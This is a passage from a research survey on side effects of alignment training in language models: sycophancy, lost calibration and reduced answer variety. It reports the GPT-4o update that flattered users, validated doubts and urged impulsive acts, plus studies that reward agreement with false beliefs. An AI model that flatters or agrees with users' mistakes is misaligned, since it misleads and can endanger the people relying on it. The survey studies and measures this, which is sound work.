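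Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions, instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A version trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its SFT checkpoint, which is the closest this work comes to a before-and-after comparison.

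The proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to such a prompt:

penalty = β × log[M(agree) / M(correct)], or zero if that is negative

In the example with β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × log(18.87 / 7.39), or 0.47. It makes the two averages equal, which keeps the model's rate of agreement at the original 30% but doesn't lower it. Among all models that agree no more often than the original, this one is closest to the result of ordinary training, as measured by KL divergence. After the correction, nearly all of the remaining agreement in the example takes the warm, persuasive form.

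A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using one penalty value for all prompts that contain a false belief. The developer must still recognise those prompts and detect agreement in the answers, and a model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues derived the correction mathematically but did not train a model with it.

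They also suggest that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a misconception tend to prefer answers that share it. The large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own questions, fits this idea. But Chatbot Arena differs from the other datasets in many ways besides this, so the figure is weak evidence.

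### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used feedback of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update was a new round of alignment training, so the relevant comparison is between two aligned releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

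The new model generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those for behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

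OpenAI began the release on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it treated the problem as a safety issue because of concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

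OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second is more specific, but neither reports an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs signal remains the company's judgement. OpenAI also noted that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured something similar across 14 models. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without any training. Anyone comparing checkpoints for sycophancy therefore has to give both the same information about the user.

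OpenAI had both versions of GPT-4o, full access to their internals and a written policy against sycophancy. It still missed the change because none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company promised to add such tests and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. Its researchers later searched a model's internals for features behind undesirable validation.

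### Less agreement, much the same heads

A good score on a sycophancy test doesn't show what has changed inside the model. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared two Meta models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share base weights but differ in alignment training. Each test prompt contained a wrong answer to a trivia question, followed by "Am I correct?" Llama 3.1 agreed 39% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Llama 3.3.

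Pandey then ranked each model's 5,120 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, by how much their output changed when the user's stated answer was wrong instead of right. A second ranking used statements that the model had to judge true or false, with no user opinion involved. The top 72 heads in the two rankings had 57 in common in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3. Pandey concludes that the heads that detect a false statement also take part in sycophancy, and that the new training masked this circuit without removing it.

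These counts compare two tasks within each model. They don't show that the 51 heads in the newer model are among the 57 in the older one, so "the same heads persisted" is an inference. Pandey got more direct evidence by removing the activation direction that separates wrong user opinions from right ones. This raised agreement with false beliefs by 10.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 and by 27 in Llama 3.3, so the newer model seems to depend more on this error signal to resist the user. However, replacing the shared heads' output with its average had no clear effect in either model, so other components can apparently perform the same function in models of this size. In the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, switching off the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged.

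Pandey warns that if training changes the behaviour but leaves the circuit in place, a different prompt might bring the sycophancy back. This is a good reason not to rely on one test format, and Pandey's own tests used only single questions, with no follow-up pressure from the user. But the surviving heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, which a model needs to correct anyone, so finding that signal intact in Llama 3.3 is not evidence of hidden sycophancy.

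Another pair of models shows that the internal measure cannot replace a behavioural one. Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B with additional preference training, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral, yet the correlation between the two head rankings was 0.846 before the training and 0.848 after it. In the other pair, sycophancy fell sharply and the overlap between the rankings also changed little, so looking only at the heads would have missed both changes.

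### Denying consciousness and attributing minds

Developers also train models not to claim to be conscious, partly because such claims can reinforce users' delusions. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training has a side effect on what models say about other minds. The study, led by researchers at Google, used aligned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

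Its main experiments alter the activations of the finished models in two ways, rather than comparing checkpoints. The first removes the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, as a stand-in for a model without safety training. The second adds a direction that separates answers affirming consciousness from answers denying it. The models then rated from 0 to 10 how much various things have mental qualities such as intentions or emotions. The table shows the average ratings, alongside those of 500 people in the United States where available.

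| Rated | People | Aligned models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | – | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Other natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Humans | – | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

Both interventions also increased stated belief in God and in the supernatural, and neither reduced the models' ability to reason about what other people think. On 95 questions from a large American social survey, both brought the models' answers closer to those of the public. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses models' tendency to attribute minds to non-human things in general.

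The aligned models rated animals well below the human average, and removing the refusal direction closed most of the gap, which supports the idea that the interventions restore human views. But the aligned models already matched people on chatbots, technology and other natural things, and both interventions moved them away. With the consciousness direction added, the models rated technology nearly the same as they rated humans. This looks more like a general readiness to attribute minds than a recovered human outlook. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a direction built from affirming and denying answers encodes a disposition to give one sort of self-report. Adding such a direction doesn't reveal what the model would have reported without alignment training.

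A model without its refusal direction also differs from a base model because it has still gone through SFT and preference training, and the deletion may affect more than refusals. Kim and colleagues compared base and aligned checkpoints only for Llama 3 8B, because they lacked the pretrained Gemma models. The angle between the refusal direction and the direction for attributing minds averaged 100 degrees in the base model and 110 in the aligned one, so the two directions had become somewhat more opposed. The angle between the refusal and consciousness directions grew from 94 to 100 degrees, while the angle between the refusal direction and the direction for reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed at 86.

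These shifts are consistent with the proposed side effect, but they reflect all of Llama's alignment training, so the effect of discouraging claims of consciousness can't be separated from the rest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether a model's denial of its own consciousness causes the lower ratings for other things. A direct test would train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with examples of such denials and one without, and give both the same questionnaire.

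## 2023 onward: lost calibration

Alignment training can change how confident a model is in an answer even when the answer stays the same. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

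### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and two bins are enough.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
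|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| More confident | 60 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14. Zero would be perfect.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 80% of the less confident answers had been right, the gap in both bins would be 0.20, and so would the ECE. Merging the bins would then give an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.77, so the ECE would drop to 0.04 because overconfidence in one bin would cancel underconfidence in the other. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

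Researchers also have to choose how to measure confidence. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability the model assigns to an answer token such as "B". On an open question, they can ask repeatedly and measure how often the model gives its most common answer. They can also ask the model to state a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another. People who use a chatbot see only its text, so they depend on the confidence it states.

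### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared token probabilities before and after alignment training on part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.007 before the training and 0.074 after it. On the multiple-choice exams elsewhere in the report, the two models were about equally accurate on average, so the training apparently changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

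The second figure looks small partly because the plot covers the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.91 and each other option 0.03, while the chosen answer is right 70% of the time and each other option 10%. The gap is 0.21 for the chosen answer and 0.07 for each other option, so the average over all four is 0.105. An ECE for all options is therefore not directly comparable with one for chosen answers.

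*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why pretraining should produce good calibration. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on yes-or-no questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Pretraining minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which here is 0.696. Lowering the model's confidence to 0.6 would reduce this loss to 0.673, the lowest possible value. Pretraining should make easy improvements like this, provided the model can work out its own confidence before it starts to answer.

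Reinforcement learning offers no such incentive. If the same model earns 1 point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, it averages 0.52 points when it picks its favourite answer 60% of the time, 0.54 at 70% and 0.60 when it always picks it. The reward therefore favours certainty unless the model can identify the exceptions. A KL penalty limits this pressure but doesn't reverse it, as in the three-answer example.

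Some loss of calibration may be a necessary consequence of an intended change. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a calibrated model has to generate some falsehoods, and interprets the GPT-4 plots as a sign that alignment training reduced falsehoods and worsened calibration as a result. However, its argument concerns generated text, while the plots cover only multiple-choice questions. A model can avoid asserting doubtful facts and still give sensible probabilities to options A to D, so the argument doesn't show that overconfidence on such questions is unavoidable.

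### Asking the model how sure it is

Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore estimated the probability of an answer by sampling ten answers and measuring how many agreed. They compared this estimate with the probability the model stated with its answer. In another version, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the guess with the highest probability. The table shows the ECE on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA.

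| Model and measure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, agreement among samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, agreement among samples | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Claude 1, stated with one guess | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| Claude 1, stated with four guesses | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |

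GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than sampling on all three tests, though on SciQ most of the gain came from considering four guesses. With one guess, Claude 1's stated confidence was worse calibrated than sampling on two of the three. Even the best calibration results on TruthfulQA were poor. Writing out reasoning first did not improve the calibration of stated confidence.

These results suggest that alignment training can distort a model's answer probabilities without removing all the information about its uncertainty. But only Llama 2 70B allowed a before-and-after comparison, in which RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities. The other models were tested only after RLHF, so the advantage of stated confidence in those models doesn't show whether RLHF improved or worsened it.

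### Recent open models

Developers seldom publish calibration results now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found no calibration figures. The newer before-and-after evidence comes from outside researchers and from open-weight models.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured token probabilities on MMLU for six pairs of base and aligned models. They tested each aligned model with and without its chat markers. Without the markers, it received the same prompt as the base model, so formatting could not explain differences between the two.

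| Model | ECE, base | ECE, aligned, no markers | ECE, aligned, with markers | Accuracy, base → aligned with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
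| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68.1% → 72.9% |

Calibration worsened in every pair, although accuracy improved. Most of the loss remained without the chat markers, so formatting accounts for only a small part of it. The larger model in each family lost less calibration. Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.42 is about what a model would score if it were right 58% of the time and completely certain of every answer.

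Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say these scores cover all four answer options, as OpenAI's do. But Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.416 is higher than that method allows at the model's accuracy, so the scores probably cover only the chosen answers. The direction of change is consistent, but the scores do not prove that these models are worse calibrated than GPT-4 was.

Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of what people ask a chatbot. If someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each open question, grouped them by meaning and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference.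 Aligned models were often overconfident.

Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but far fewer than 100% of the samples reached it. The theory requires that a model can predict its final answer before working through the problem, which it often cannot do when the problem is hard. Comparing a base model that answers directly with an aligned model that reasons first would therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of reasoning.

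Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models: Mistral 7B, a version trained with SFT, and a version trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT, unlike DPO, uses the same type of loss as pretraining.

SFT can still harm calibration, however. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) discusses miscalibration after SFT alone and suggests that the cause may be the difference between the training examples and the test questions. That is compatible with the theory, which predicts good calibration only on text similar to the training data. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than 100% probability and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. In the same paper, it reduced calibration error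 in every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

### More confident in its own answers

Chat markers add a smaller problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each aligned model a question and one of its four possible answers, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's. The models rated the same answer higher when it was in their own turn, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose among phrases from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gap was 11 points for stated percentages.

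A model that simply deferred to users would instead trust the user's answer more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. The difference in wording between the two prompts, "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, may contribute a little. Base models have no turns, so the experiment doesn't measure how much alignment training changed this tendency.

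The finding leads to a simple remedy: putting the model's answer in the user's turn before asking for a confidence rating. On MMLU this lowered the ECE for stated percentages by 0.18 on average. But the models rated each of the four options, three of which were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have helped. The remedy also worked on answers to open questions, where that objection is weaker, but the gains were smaller: 0.08 for school-level mathematics, 0.06 for TruthfulQA and 0.15 for MMLU without the listed options.

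In the test with all four options, stated percentages were much less well calibrated than token probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the aligned ones with chat markers. This does not refute the 2023 result, because Tian and colleagues asked models about answers the models had chosen, which were often right. In this test, a model that answered "100%" every time would have an ECE of 0.75. Still, both averages show that stated confidence that is well calibrated in one setting may not be in another.

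### Does training to agree make it worse?

Rewarding a model for agreeing with mistaken users might also make it more confident in wrong answers. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Reinforcement learning gave the model 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, took away 1 point for contradicting it, and added up to half a point for confident language. A control model received SFT on correct trivia answers. All the models then answered 1,000 MMLU questions.

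The expected calibration error was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model trained to agree. The rise of 0.006 over the starting model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and neither was the difference from the control (p = 0.41).

The "collapse" in the title is therefore a prediction about stronger training. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect either, because the uncertainty range around each ECE is about 0.05 wide. Sahoo describes the starting model both as raw pretrained weights and as instruction-tuned, and before the experiment the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. It had probably already gone through alignment training. If so, the comparison measures only the effect of additional training.

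### Rescaling as a repair

One reply to these findings is that developers can restore much of the lost calibration after alignment training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature above 1 reduces the model's confidence. Researchers choose the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

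In the two-bin example, T = 2.5 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76 and one of 0.60 to 0.54, close to the accuracies of 0.75 and 0.55. The ECE falls from 0.14 to about 0.01. The model still chooses the same answers. Rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gave both a confidence of 0.95, because it lowers both equally.

The benefit of recalibration varies widely. Tian and colleagues found that when GPT-4's confidence was estimated from agreement among ten samples, fitting a single temperature lowered the ECE from 0.219 to 0.165 on SciQ and from 0.078 to 0.067 on TriviaQA. A likely reason for the small gains is that when all ten samples agree, the estimated probabilities are 1 and 0, which temperature scaling can't change. When GPT-4 gave one guess and stated its confidence, temperature scaling lowered the ECE more on SciQ, from 0.201 to 0.084, but raised it slightly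 on TriviaQA.

More flexible corrections do better. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions. Its method transforms the scores before fitting a correction, and the average ECE on new questions was below 0.05 for most benchmarks. Sahoo used matrix scaling, which can adjust each of the four options separately. Fitted on 200 questions and tested on 800 others, it reduced the ECE of the model trained to agree from 0.107 to 0.042. After the same correction, the starting model had an ECE of 0.060 and the control had 0.037. The gap of 0.005 between the control and the model trained to agree is weak evidence of lasting damage on a test of 800 questions, although Sahoo emphasises it.

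Rescaling can thus repair much of the average error when developers have usable probabilities and suitable questions for fitting the correction. It is less clear whether one correction works for everything people ask. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that rewording a question changed the chat model's answers more than the base model's. A correction fitted to one wording may therefore fail on another. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct the aligned one, but users of closed models don't have the base checkpoint. Rescaling token probabilities also doesn't change the confidence a chatbot expresses in words.

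### Guessing instead of declining

The firm Artificial Analysis measures a related behaviour with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The firm's post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, and its post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

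A model with little knowledge can still have a low rate. In September 2026, before the Gemini result, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that declined every question would score zero. The rate also doesn't measure calibration, because it records whether a model answers, not how confident it is. Finally, these figures compare finished models from different developers. Without results for the base models, they cannot show whether alignment training made GPT-6.2 Astra more likely to guess or Gemini 4 Argon more likely to decline.

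## 2023 onward: less varied answers

When training concentrates probability on one answer, as in the three-answer example, the model becomes overconfident and gives that answer more often. Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse", after the mode, the most likely answer.

### Measures of variety

The entropy of the next token measures how widely a model spreads its probability at each step. Other measures use finished answers. One is the share of distinct sequences among all sequences of one to five words in a set of answers. Another compares meanings. Researchers use a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts. The semantic diversity of the set is one minus the average similarity.

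These measures can disagree. Suppose two models each have three equally likely answers to a request for advice about pets.

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| A dog would suit you | You should get a dog |
| Consider adopting some friendly puppy | You should get a parrot |
| Why not get one hound | You should get a snake |

Model A's 15 words are all different, while Model B uses only 7 different words out of 15. But A always recommends a dog, and B recommends three different animals. If each word is one token, next-token entropy doesn't distinguish the models. Only one word is uncertain in each, the first in A and the last in B, and the entropy at that point is 1.10 nats in both.

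O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on token-level variety and on the variety of finished answers.

Researchers also distinguish variety within a prompt, measured by sampling many answers to one prompt, from variety across prompts, measured by taking one answer to each of many prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no variety of the first kind, though its answers to different prompts may still vary a lot.

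### Variety and generalisation under RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) published an early comparison of training methods, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This uses the same reward as RLHF but doesn't change the model's weights.

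The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, though a measure based on contradictions between summaries showed no meaningful difference. The gap was much smaller when comparing summaries of different posts. Best-of-n sampling, which also uses the reward model, kept at least about as much variety across posts as SFT did, so the reward model alone can't explain the loss of variety.

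RLHF did better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model beat the SFT model on both Reddit posts and news articles, although the quality of both models fell by a similar amount on the news articles. In a separate instruction-following test, RLHF generalised much better than SFT to requests with several steps, which were the least like the training data.

According to the formula for ideal preference training, a larger KL penalty should preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, answers to the same prompt became less varied. This suggests that training had not reached the ideal distribution. They also saw no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures of variety suit short texts better than long ones.

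### Simulated people

Some social scientists have proposed using language models in place of human participants. That requires the simulated people to differ from one another while each stays fairly consistent. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested this with five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Each model simulated 150 people, who chose a colour for each of 199 words, twice. The researchers then compared how much the choices varied between people with how much each person's two choices for the same word differed.

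Real people scored 15.82 on this measure, and no model reached that level. Preference-trained models scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts, a statistically significant but small difference on this scale. The researchers also asked which animals or politicians were most alike, and used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment lowered it by about 0.08 in the models.

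Murthy and colleagues excluded the study's one base model because it gave too many invalid answers. Their results therefore concern preference training applied to models that had already been fine-tuned in other ways. They also found that putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question raised diversity more than describing a persona did, so a higher diversity score can evidently come from noise.

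### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks need unpredictable answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's aligned version and three versions from the openly documented Tulu project, which stop after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favoured 7, while the base model favoured it only slightly. By a standard statistical measure, the aligned models' answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base model's.

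When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the three larger Tulu models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did because they avoided repeats. Every aligned model most often produced a sequence with no repeats, which occurs in only about one in 650 random sequences of this kind. The base model most often repeated three numbers, as a random process would.

West and Potts also had the models play 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors, and a game of hide and seek, against a program that could read their move probabilities. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the 70-billion-parameter models.

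| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's aligned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT accounts for more than half of Tulu's decline at hide and seek but only about a third at rock paper scissors. DPO accounts for nearly all the rest in both games.

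People compared pairs of four-line poems by the base model and two aligned models. On each of the four topics, the base model wrote the poem judged most original, but never the one judged most pleasant. Raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only five poems per model on each topic, but it could help explain why training on preferences might discourage originality.

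### Sameness across companies

Models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page about success.

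Random pairs of answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but that is a weak baseline because such answers share no topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The convergence is therefore real but smaller than the first baseline implied.

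In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original study's answers, and it found rivers in 90.2% but weaving in only 3.3%. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers to compare with the models' answers. The studies also didn't compare the models with their own base versions, so the similarity might come from shared pretraining text as much as from alignment training.

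### Which stage narrows the answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through every stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and removed any written reasoning before measuring diversity. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

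| Variant | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both variants ended at about the same level but lost their variety at different stages. The examples for Think's SFT came from only two models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data matters as well as the training method. The two sets of examples differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

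Other studies disagree about SFT. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of the target data. These results are compatible if SFT mainly copies the variety of its examples, since it would then reduce variety when the examples are narrow but not necessarily when they are broad.

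The Olmo variants resemble Model A in the pet example. Think's stories scored 0.80 for distinct word sequences, up from the base model's 0.23, but their semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The word-sequence score alone would have suggested that training made the stories more varied. Switching off Think's written reasoning did not restore the diversity, so reasoning before answering isn't the cause.

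Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they were right on school-level mathematics 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They may have stayed varied partly because training changed them less.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

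Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the people who judge answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability) + noise

where α (alpha) is the strength of the preference for familiar text. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out. Putting this reward into the formula for ideal preference training, with the base model as the reference, gives

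new probability = base probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β) / Z

If α is positive, the exponent on the base probability is greater than 1, so training shifts probability from rare answers to likely ones. Suppose three jokes are equally good and have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α equals β, training squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most common joke becomes more likely even though it is no better than the others.

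To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. They checked whether raters had found the more probable answer in each pair more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

So raters favoured text to which a base model assigns a high probability. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign a higher probability to clear writing, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text could be a preference for better writing. The test also used the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so the estimates can't be used directly in the exponent. The theory also cannot explain Think's large loss of variety during SFT, which came before any preference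 training.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. The most likely reply is then a varied list, even if asking for one joke would most likely produce the same joke every time. In creative writing, this method raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts, and in one comparison it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. It also increased diversity more than asking for a list without probabilities.

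This suggests that alignment training suppresses much of the variety without erasing it. The evidence is indirect, since a model writing a list can avoid repeating earlier items, which it can't do across separate conversations. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided that problem by sampling each answer separately. They reworded their request for metaphors in five ways, such as telling the model to avoid clichés. Every rewording increased diversity as measured by embeddings. With the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and many more answers could not be classified.

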